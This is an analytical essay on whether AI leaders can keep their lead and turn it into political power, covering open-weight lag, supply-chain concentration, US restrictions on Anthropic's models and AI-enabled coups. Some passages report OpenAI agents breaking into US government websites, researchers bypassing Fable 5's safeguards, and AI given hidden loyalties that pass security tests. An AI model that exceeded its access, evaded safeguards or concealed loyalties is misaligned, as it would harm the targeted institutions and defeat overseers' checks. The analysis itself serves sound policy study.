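Leading AI companies might also stop increasing their spending so quickly. They can only keep multiplying it if their revenue grows enough to pay for it, and Fogelson and colleagues think the gap in compute itself could shrink if revenue falls short. Revenue is more likely to fall short if customers are content with cheap AI and won't pay for the next model. Governments and armies could still pay for it, but they would have to cover more of the cost themselves.

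### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models provide the best evidence of how quickly cheaper AI follows the frontier. The usual method is to find when a closed model first reached an open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

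These figures change with every release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights in November. Epoch AI averaged the lag over every day from January to late May 2026 and found that it was four months. This counts an open-weight model as caught up when the closed model is not clearly better. If the open-weight model had to score higher, the average would be six months. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. Open-weight models are therefore staying a few months behind the best closed models.

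The true lag is probably longer than these averages suggest. Developers can tune their models to do well on published tests, and Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on tests with secret questions. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, puts the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Companies also don't release all of their best models, so the lag may be longer than public comparisons show.

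Releasing a model only to chosen users doesn't keep its abilities scarce for long. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish without help. Anthropic gave access only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. About five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, could also build such attacks. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) gives a slightly longer lag for GLM-5.3, of six to seven months, based on Epoch AI's measure of cyber skill.

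The theory suggests that cheaper models should lag further on long tasks, and some evidence supports this. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an earlier model, GLM-5.2, on short cyber tasks and on a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about twenty hours. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks, but only one from almost seven months earlier on the long attack. AISI calls the long-attack result weaker evidence because it ran fewer such tests. The overall gap of four to seven months was smaller than the six to ten months AISI had measured through most of 2025.

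Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from the evaluation organisation METR to estimate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones on task length, which is how long a person would need for tasks that an AI completes successfully half the time. The lag was about 4.4 months in September, so the best closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long. But task length was doubling every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months, even though this measure has no upper limit.

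That would contradict the worked example, in which the gap in task length keeps growing. One reason for the difference is that open-weight developers can raise their spending and can train a model on the answers of a better one, a method called distillation. Epoch AI's data suggest that they have needed much less compute than the leaders. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored almost as high as OpenAI's GPT-5 less than six months later, with about a tenth of the training compute, although the figure for GPT-5 is a rough guess. Copying helps a follower stay close to the leader, but it helps less with overtaking, because a developer in the lead has no better model to copy. The open-weight developers' faster growth may slow as they approach the frontier.

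The open-weight models most people run at home are also weaker than the best ones. Mozilla reports that the best model that fits on a single graphics chip scores 23 points below the leader on a widely used index, while the best that fits on a single server scores ten points below. This gap may not matter for a goal that requires only a certain level of ability, since the price of that ability keeps falling. The lowest price for a model as good as GPT-4, the best model of 2023, fell about sixtyfold in 45 months.

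Even if everyone had equally good models, organisations with more compute could still run more copies. Using extra compute on a single task tends to bring diminishing returns, according to Fogelson and colleagues, but an organisation can also use it on more tasks. They leave open how this would affect the gap in economic returns.

### Could AI research by AI widen the lead?

A leading company could use its best models to develop better ones. If AI made research much faster, a small lead could grow, because the company with the best models would also make the fastest progress. It could keep its discoveries secret and use its newest models before anyone else had access to them.

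OpenAI's agents already do a substantial share of such work. In October 2026, they succeeded at 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks, twice the 23% that OpenAI reported for March. But their ability is uneven. Udinmwen notes that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the work of running a finished model.

These success rates don't show how much faster research is going. If agents did 46% of a project's work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the project would finish 1.85 times as fast, since 54% of the work would remain. The real gain could be smaller, because people must check what the agents produce and experiments have to wait for chips. It could be larger if agents tried many ideas that people wouldn't have had time to try.

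Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported in the same month that AI had not significantly sped up its own progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The laboratory's internal index of AI capability had been rising at a steady rate. Then, in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said that a major factor in its recent gains was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors. The News International reported this in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

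The two statements may be compatible. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a laboratory needs more and more research effort just to keep progress steady. AI could supply much of that extra effort without speeding up overall progress. The interview also came a month later, and the effect of AI may have grown by then. Neither statement shows that Google DeepMind is progressing faster than its rivals, which also use AI for research.

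If the frontier developer in the worked example improved its algorithms 1.85 times as fast as everyone else for ten years, and none of the extra progress leaked, the gap in errors would be 1.13 points instead of 0.96, a barely noticeable difference. But the frontier model could handle tasks of about 1,220 steps instead of 318, while the fixed-budget model would still be limited to 58-step tasks.

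Leaks and copying would reduce this advantage, and an open-weight model a few months behind the frontier can do AI research too. But if AI sped up everyone's research, even an unchanged lag would leave a larger gap in ability. The length of tasks that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so with open-weight models 4.4 months behind, closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long. If that length doubled every 2.75 months, the same lag would let closed models handle tasks three times as long.

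## Who controls the best models, and who decides who may use them?

A lead of a few months gives an actor power only if the actor can keep the best models from others during that time. Premise 4, that few actors control the best AI, depends on how many companies can build such models and who can cut off access to them.

### Concentration along the supply chain

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. If *n* companies have market shares of *s₁*, *s₂*, …, *sₙ* per cent, the index is

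H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculates the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration, for several stages of AI production. The index is the sum of the squares of each company's percentage market share, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal companies score 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal companies that would have the same score. US competition authorities call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

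| Stage | Index | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory AI chips need | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Use of frontier models | 1,150 | 8.7 |

The AI supply chain is most concentrated in the stages furthest from the user. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. One company does close to 90% of the advanced packaging, and three supply nearly all the high-bandwidth memory. These inputs are a small part of the cost of the finished product, so Akimitsu finds that a higher price for one of them would hardly matter. The danger is that a supplier or its government withholds the input altogether.

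The use of frontier models looks competitive by comparison, but this figure is a poor measure of who has the best AI. It measures how much people use each company's models for any purpose. If one company had a model that nobody could match and gave it to only a hundred organisations, its share of use and the index would barely change.

Computing power is also concentrated by country. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the US and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems. China appears to have a much smaller share than the US, because the Chinese company Huawei makes far fewer AI chips than the American company Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's supply of usable high-bandwidth memory in 2026 is 73 times Huawei's. Nvidia also gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so its chips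 provide roughly 200 times as much in total. By 2028 the ratio would still be about 100 to 1.

Chinese developers also use foreign chips, so US export policy affects how much compute they have. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce domestically until at least 2028. Despite the shortage of compute, Moonshot has stayed within a few months of the leading American developers.

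AI developers don't always own the computers they depend on. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's data centres have the computing power of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. But OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute on long-term contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Anthropic uses Colossus 1, a data centre owned by its rival SpaceXAI. A data centre's owner could in principle cut off a developer, but it would lose a very large customer.

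### Why few companies reach the frontier

The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra argued in 2025 that the market for the most capable models tends towards concentration. According to Akimitsu's summary, they attribute this to economies of scale and scope in compute, data and skilled staff.

Economies of scale come from high fixed costs. Suppose a model costs $10 billion to develop and $1 an hour to run. A company that sells ten billion hours of its work breaks even at $2 an hour, but one that sells a billion hours has to charge $11. Economies of scope arise because the same model can write software, summarise contracts and analyse scientific data, so a company that sells it in all three markets pays to develop it only once. The company with the most revenue can spend the most on the next model, which helps it keep its customers.

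A simple calculation shows how many companies such a market can support. Let *M* be what all customers together pay in a year, beyond the cost of running the models, and let *F* be what each company must spend in a year to stay at the frontier. If *N* companies share the market equally, they can all cover their costs only if

N ≤ M/F

With *M* at $100 billion and *F* at $10 billion, there is room for ten companies. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that frontier costs rise between twofold and 3.5-fold each year. If *F* grew 2.5-fold and *M* doubled every year, there would be room for six companies after two years. If *M* stayed the same, there would be room for only one. Consumers who are content with the models they have could therefore make the frontier more concentrated, because they would stop paying for more advanced ones.

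So far, competition is stronger than this argument implies. In the comparison that accompanies Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company's public model Fable 5.2 scores 69.9% on a test of long software projects, against 65.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 61.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. On a test of business workflows, Google's model leads with 53.9%, against 51.4% for Fable 5.2. The order also changes quickly. Anthropic's previous model, Fable 5.1, scored 56.3% on the software test, below both rivals. The company with the most compute doesn't always lead, either. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic had significantly less compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025, a few months before it announced Mythos Preview. Developers of open-weight models also put pressure on all three companies.

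Some of this competition may be temporary. Woodward and Rogoyski note that most frontier developers carry more debt relative to their income than would be acceptable in almost any other industry. Investors are funding more companies than current revenue can support, and some of those companies could fail or merge if the funding runs out.

Competition also limits governments less than it limits companies. A customer who dislikes one company's terms can go to another, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all American, and the US government can regulate all three.

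### Restricted access to Mythos and Fable

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking abilities, to roughly 50 partners instead of the public, to give the software industry time to prepare. Willison (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary* that this precaution seemed necessary.

Anthropic still chose who could use Mythos, but the White House soon became involved in the decision. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reports a meeting on 17 April, while the administration was seeking wider access. But the White House objected to Anthropic's plan to add about 70 companies, citing security and a shortage of compute, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Axios' *Washington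 has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reports that Anthropic denied compute was a constraint. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new partners in more than 15 countries, after several weeks of work with the government and others.

A week later Anthropic released two versions of its next model. The public one, Fable 5, had safeguards that blocked many requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners. On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before providing either version to any foreign person anywhere. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that this included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the US. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reports that the company had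 no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everybody that night.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tested weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, and found that they could do the same. If so, the order kept little from attackers who already had those models. Officials still had some reason to worry, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model, and a more complete bypass could have given the public Mythos 5's hacking abilities.

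On 26 June the department allowed some trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026) describes them as American organisations. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026) reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocked more requests that were harmless. Anthropic promised the government compute for testing and research, and more early access to important new models.

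The order had an uncertain legal basis. Mayer Brown, a law firm, notes that the department had never before treated an AI model itself as a technology subject to export controls. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had advised that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which would be largely unnecessary if the department already had that power. One customer with employees in Canada sued. But Anthropic complied within hours, and the controls ended after 18 days, leaving very little time for a court to settle a new legal question. The government could therefore make the final decision on a release even if its legal argument was weak.

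The government could also restrict access to a model without a formal order. At the government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and it told officials who they were. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports the request and the end of the controls on Fable.

Anthropic offers two versions of its best model. Fable 5.2 is available to the public, while Mythos 5.2 is available only to security teams and life scientists vetted by the company. Anthropic extended this access to government security teams on 30 November (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026). Customers pay at least $8 for every million tokens that Mythos 5.2 reads and $40 for every million that it writes, so vetting keeps more people out than the price does. For most purposes the public is missing very little. On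 a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scores 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scores 75.3%.

This division is milder than the two-tier world originally feared, because Anthropic withholds particular dangerous abilities and sells the rest. But a developer could use the same kind of filter to reserve the best help with lobbying or military planning for a few customers, and the public would have trouble telling whether safety was the real reason.

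### The dispute over military use

The US government and Anthropic were in conflict before the June order. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the conflict began. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department of War, as the administration calls the Department of Defense, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It thought Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI would make possible.

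On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. The court later pointed out that these threats were inconsistent, since one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it.

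The restrictions gave Anthropic little control because they existed only in the contract. The company could not enforce them technically or see directly how the department used Claude. Its real power was to refuse to sign, but Hegseth said the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. Competition between near-equal developers thus weakened the company's position against the state. A company with an unmatched model would be harder to replace, and within two months of the ban the administration was seeking wider access to Mythos.

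A democratic argument for the government's position is that voters elect the president, who commands the armed forces, but not the heads of AI companies. The America First Policy Institute accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier the military depends on should not keep control over lawful uses of its technology (Thayer, 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). Amodei agreed that military decisions belonged to the department.

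This argument supports the department's right to buy from another supplier, but it is a much weaker justification for barring contractors from dealing with Anthropic even on work unrelated to the military. If a government can do that, every developer has a reason to drop any limit that officials dislike, including one that protects citizens from surveillance.

The courts have disagreed about how far the government may go. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, but confirmed that the department could choose its own suppliers. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation, made under a different law. In the majority's view, the department reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it performing national security work (Huamani,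 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The California judge had found no articulable reason to believe that Anthropic would sabotage its model.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and contracts. The courts have not settled whether it can punish a developer for insisting on limits.

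### Countries that depend on foreign models

Americans who disliked the June order could challenge it in court or vote against the administration at the next election. People in other democracies could do much less. The UK's AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, but British users lost access to the model along with everyone else. When the government first relaxed the controls on Mythos 5, it approved only US organisations, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating over its international partners.

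Woodward and Rogoyski call such countries "dependent states" and argue that the US can withdraw access within days, even from allies. They expect this to matter more as AI is increasingly used to defend hospitals, banks and power grids. The danger is mostly in the future, because attackers still succeed mainly through basic weaknesses such as default passwords and software without the latest security fixes. A government that depended on a foreign model for its daily work would be more exposed. The supplier's government could threaten to cut it off during a trade dispute, and voters in the dependent country could not remove the officials who made the threat.

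Few countries could avoid relying on foreign AI by training their own frontier models, since costs are rising fast and most of the compute is elsewhere. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend a mix of measures, including guaranteed access agreements, shared regional capability, and domestic data centres that can run models trained abroad.

Open-weight models are the cheapest protection against losing access, because nobody can withdraw a model that a country has already downloaded. Woodward and Rogoyski find them more capable than people commonly assume. In a joint British and American test, Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. But the best open-weight models are Chinese, so a democracy that relied on them would depend on Chinese companies to keep publishing new ones and might face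 American pressure to stop using them.

Some dependent countries also have leverage. The Netherlands could restrict exports of ASML's machines, and South Korean companies make much of the world's high-bandwidth memory. But these threats work more slowly than the American order, which took effect in one evening. Chip factories could keep using the machines they already had, so a Dutch ban might take years to reduce the supply of AI chips.

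## Can a lead in AI be turned into political power?

Premise 5 is that a lead in AI gives its holder political power. Power here means the ability to secure an outcome even when others resist, a definition Stead and Hobbs take from Weber. A better model doesn't provide this by itself, because its owner still has to persuade people, break into their computers, pay them or force them. A lead helps with some of these much more than with others.

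### Persuasion

Extra compute seems to give a fairly weak advantage in persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models. The researchers told each model to argue for a position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group.

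The models' training compute varied more than ten-thousandfold. On average, a model with ten times the compute moved people's ratings by 1.6 points more. Other differences mattered at least as much. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that were about the same size but had different post-training differed by 3.5 points in how far they moved ratings. Post-training is the stage in which a developer takes a model that has learned to predict text and trains it to hold conversations and follow instructions.

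| Change | Points of persuasion added |
|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute | 1.6 |
| A hundred times the training compute | 3.2 |
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o | 3.5 |
| Sending the most promising of at least 12 draft replies (open-weight models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Tailoring the argument to the individual | 0.4 |

The researchers trained a second model to predict which draft reply would be most persuasive, and used it to choose between drafts. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, from about six points to nine, making it at least as persuasive as the 2024 version of GPT-4o.

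An actor whose only advantage is compute could therefore lose to a rival with a tenth of the compute and better post-training. If both used the best methods, the leader would keep an edge of perhaps 1.6 points. In the earlier worked example, the frontier developer has 59,000 times as much effective compute as the fixed-budget developer after ten years. That lead would add about 7.6 points if the trend held that far, but nobody has tested whether it would, and ratings can't rise above 100. A more realistic danger is that one company keeps a post-training method secret. Hackenburg and colleagues think privileged access to such methods could give powerful actors a substantial advantage.

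AI already persuades better than expert humans in text conversations, as Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues and paid them to prepare. AI still moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. It also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In another experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and talking to AI by 21 pence.

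Most of AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart. But open-weight models can also write long replies quickly, so AI's advantage over people doesn't imply that the best AI has a similar advantage over cheap AI.

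The effects also faded. In a follow-up five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Fading matters less for a campaign that reaches voters in the last week before an election, or for a company whose chatbot people consult every day.

Compute would hardly limit such a campaign. At the price of Mythos 5.2, a conversation with six replies of 294 words costs less than 20 cents, so ten million conversations would cost less than $2 million, unless the model does a lot of reasoning before each reply. Getting people to take part is harder, since few voters would choose to spend a quarter of an hour arguing about policy with a party's chatbot. Companies whose chatbots people already use don't have this problem. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that such companies could also decide which positions their models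 will argue for, and so gain influence even if every campaign had equal access to the models. This power comes from having many users, so a company could have it without the best model.

### Cyber operations

A lead is more useful in hacking, though possibly not for long. Görgen reports in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (2026) that OpenAI's agents got into websites run by two US government bodies earlier that year: the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. OpenAI acknowledged this in September. But to gain a hold over a government, an intruder would also have to find something worth stealing or disrupting, and then exploit it without provoking a response that outweighed the gain.

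A temporary lead in AI can have lasting effects. Open-weight models have been matching the cyber skills of the best closed models after roughly four to seven months. During those months, the leader can help defenders, as Anthropic did by giving them early access to Mythos Preview, or attack them. An attacker could copy confidential files and would still have them after everyone else caught up.

A company that used its AI model to attack its own government would take an enormous risk, because the police could arrest its executives and seize its data centres. A government that used the same model to spy on journalists or opposition parties would face less risk, since it controls the police. Courts and the press could still expose the spying, as they have with illegal surveillance before.

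### Wealth

The owner of the best AI could also become rich enough to influence politics, for example by hiring lobbyists, paying for election campaigns or buying newspapers. How rich they become would depend on the gap between the best AI and the next best. Suppose the best model saves a law firm $100 an hour and a cheap one saves it $80. The firm will pay at most $20 an hour more for the best model. With close competition, customers would get most of the benefit.

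The world's income is far from concentrated in a single country or company. According to 80,000 Hours, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's GDP and no company earns as much as 1%. A company that earned 0.5% and doubled its share every year would pass a quarter in the sixth year. No large company has sustained anything like that growth, but none has been able to copy its best workers, as AI might allow.

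*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how wealth and political influence could reinforce each other. Companies that profit from replacing people with AI have a reason to spend money on shaping policy and public opinion to favour that replacement. If they succeed, they make more money and can spend more on influence. This could happen without anyone planning to seize power and without any single company being far ahead, for example if ten equally matched companies all wanted the same laws.

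Wealth is also easier to take away than the other advantages. A government can tax a rich company, break it up or cancel its contracts if enough officials and voters want it to. Wealth gives a company political power only to the extent that the company can use it to prevent this.

### Force, and the people who can refuse orders

The argument that AI could help someone seize power outright is mostly that it could replace the people whose cooperation they would otherwise need. A general who orders an illegal attack on parliament needs officers to pass on the order and soldiers to carry it out. A president who wants to imprison opponents needs police, prosecutors and clerks. Any of them can refuse, delay or warn others, and a plotter who knows this may never try.

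A simple calculation shows how much the number of people matters. If a plot needs *n* people, and each independently has a chance *p* of refusing and exposing it, the chance that nobody does is

(1 − p)^n

If each person involved has a 5% chance of exposing a plot, one that needs 100 people stays secret about 0.6% of the time, compared with about 60% for one that needs ten. The calculation is too simple for a real coup, because soldiers watch each other and often join whichever side they expect to win. But it shows why replacing 90 of the 100 people with obedient machines would make the plot so much more likely to stay secret.

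In a Forethought study, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar identify three risk factors for coups enabled by AI that surpasses top human experts in areas such as strategy, weapons development and hacking.

1. Leaders could staff an army or a government with AI that is loyal only to them. Soldiers and officials who might have refused an order would no longer be there, and strikes would do little if machines could take over the strikers' jobs.
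2. Someone could give AI a hidden loyalty. It would appear to follow the law and pass security tests, but act for a small group when the moment came. A chief executive who had already replaced employees with loyal AI could have it build the same loyalty into the next generation of models without any other person knowing.
3. A few people could have exclusive access to AI with the most dangerous abilities, and use it to gain power step by step until a coup became possible.

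Only exclusive access requires a lead over everyone else. A head of government with loyal AI soldiers could use them against citizens who had equally intelligent chatbots, because the chatbots would have no weapons. Hidden loyalties could also spread through a model no better than its rivals if the army bought it. If open-weight models caught up with the frontier, they would remove much of the danger from exclusive access but little of the danger from loyal AI.

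AI could also make a coup harder. Copies of the same model are likely to make the same decision, so if the model refuses illegal orders, all the copies probably will. Human soldiers under pressure are less reliable. The outcome would depend on who trained the model, who could change its instructions and whether anyone else could check what they had done. Forethought expects armies to be cautious about fully autonomous weapons, but thinks competing armies could easily rush to adopt them without adequate safeguards.

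Power could also shift without a coup. Alan Rozenshtein argues in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025) that human limitations constrained earlier expansions of US presidential power, and that AI removes those constraints. For example, a president can read only a tiny fraction of what federal agencies write. An AI system that read all of it could report every official who was slow to carry out the president's wishes, including those who delayed because the wishes were illegal.

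### Whom would rulers still depend on?

AI surveillance already helps repressive governments. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* uses the Chinese region of Xinjiang as its main example. The authorities there combine biometric data, phone tracking and AI-generated risk scores to monitor the Uyghur population. Facial recognition and movement tracking have made it much harder for dissidents to organise anonymously. But activists can also use AI to organise and to investigate officials. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026) concludes that autocrats now find it far harder to hide corruption.

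A regime that uses AI to find dissidents still needs people to arrest them, and those people can shirk, defect or disobey. Jie (Jason) Lian calls this a "last-mile problem" in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (2026). *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) also argues that AI repression has inherent weaknesses. One likely weakness is false alarms. Suppose a country of ten million people has 1,000 secret organisers, and an AI system wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The police would have about 100,000 innocent people to investigate. A better system that wrongly flagged 0.1% would still give them about 10,000. Even a ruler who didn't care about jailing innocent people would need many police officers to do it and would make many enemies.

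Robots could eventually solve this problem for the ruler, who would still need people to run them. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026), by the political scientist Seva Gunitsky, discusses such subordinates and is based on an article he wrote with the security expert Bruce Schneier. Dictators have usually had to choose between capable subordinates, who might overthrow them, and loyal but incompetent ones. AI seems to offer them competence without the danger of betrayal. Russia's digital development minister has suggested that AI could replace half the country's officials, and the United Arab Emirates plans for AI agents to take over half of federal government operations within two years.

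Gunitsky thinks rulers who rely on AI would come to depend on the engineers who maintain it. He compares them to the Praetorian Guard, the Roman emperors' bodyguards, who sometimes chose the next emperor. The engineers could decide which threats the ruler sees, or delay a warning by a few hours during a rebellion, and the ruler would not understand their work well enough to notice. Officials whom AI monitors can also resist. A Chinese system called Zero Trust compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for offences such as embezzlement. Local governments began to abandon it in 2019 under pressure from those officials.

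Gunitsky's argument depends on AI continuing to need human engineers, which he expects for the foreseeable future. OpenAI's agents still fail at most complex coding tasks for running models, so AI companies need their engineers for now. Even if he is right, a few dozen engineers are a poor substitute for an army of citizens, because they might sell their loyalty to another strongman instead of restoring elections.

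Most autocracies would also have to rent the best AI from abroad. OpenAI and the software company Oracle will operate the UAE's largest AI data centre, so the US government could interrupt the service, as it did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. This limit on Gulf monarchs does not apply to an American president.

### Depending on the leader for protection

In *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra describes how a company could gain power without attacking anyone. She starts from the fact that police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Similarly, software developers already need AI to fix flaws as fast as AI can find them. Auditors may soon need it to detect AI-run fraud, and armies may need it to defend against other armies' AI.

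This dependence is fairly harmless if there are several good suppliers, as there are now. Cotra notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other for the last two years. But if AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months will mean a much larger gap in ability. The length of the tasks that the best closed models can complete now doubles every 5.5 months, so a developer with a two-month lead has models that can complete tasks about 1.3 times as long as its rivals' models can. If task length doubled every half month, the same lead would make that 16 times as long.

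Cotra thinks the leading company's AI could become so much better than any other that nothing else could defend against it. In her example, people would have to rely on Claude to protect them from Claude. The police and the army would depend on one company, which could threaten to withdraw its AI or could train it to obey the company's chief executive. The company could also keep its best models for itself and use them to develop advanced weapons. Cotra proposes rules on access to companies' internal models and on whom those models must obey.

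Her argument depends on AI research speeding up a lot, and quickly. Google DeepMind's steady progress up to October is evidence against such a speedup, although one of its leaders has since called AI's help a major factor in the company's recent gains. She also assumes that rivals can't copy the leader during the crucial months. Distillation has helped open-weight developers stay close to the frontier, but it would be harder if the leader never released its best model.

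An AI's ability to do long tasks isn't the same as its ability to defend a country, either. If a defender only needs to fix every serious flaw in its software, an AI that can do this is enough, even if the attacker has a better one. Cotra's conclusion is most plausible for drones, propaganda and other threats that have no permanent fix.

Linch, a commenter on Cotra's essay, thinks governments will probably nationalise AI companies, or at least take a lot of control over their models, before any company gets this far. That would protect the state from the company but give the head of government the power that Cotra feared the company would have.

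### How likely is an extreme outcome?

*Paths to extreme power concentration*, published in Forethought's newsletter in November 2026, estimates about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The author, who uses the name nonplus on the forum LessWrong, attributes about 8 percentage points of this to routes that involve only AI company leaders, and most of the rest to heads of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and a democratic head of government joining forces with a leading AI company.

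These figures assume that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, arrives this century. They also assume that developers solve the alignment problem, so that AI reliably does what the people who control it intend. The overall probability depends on how likely someone finds these assumptions. If *q* is the chance that both hold, and *r* is the risk if they don't, it is

0.23q + r(1 − q)

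Someone who puts *q* at 50% and *r* near zero would get about 12%. A small *r* makes sense because without superintelligence, it is hard to see how 25 people could control the whole future, and without alignment, the AI itself might be in control instead.

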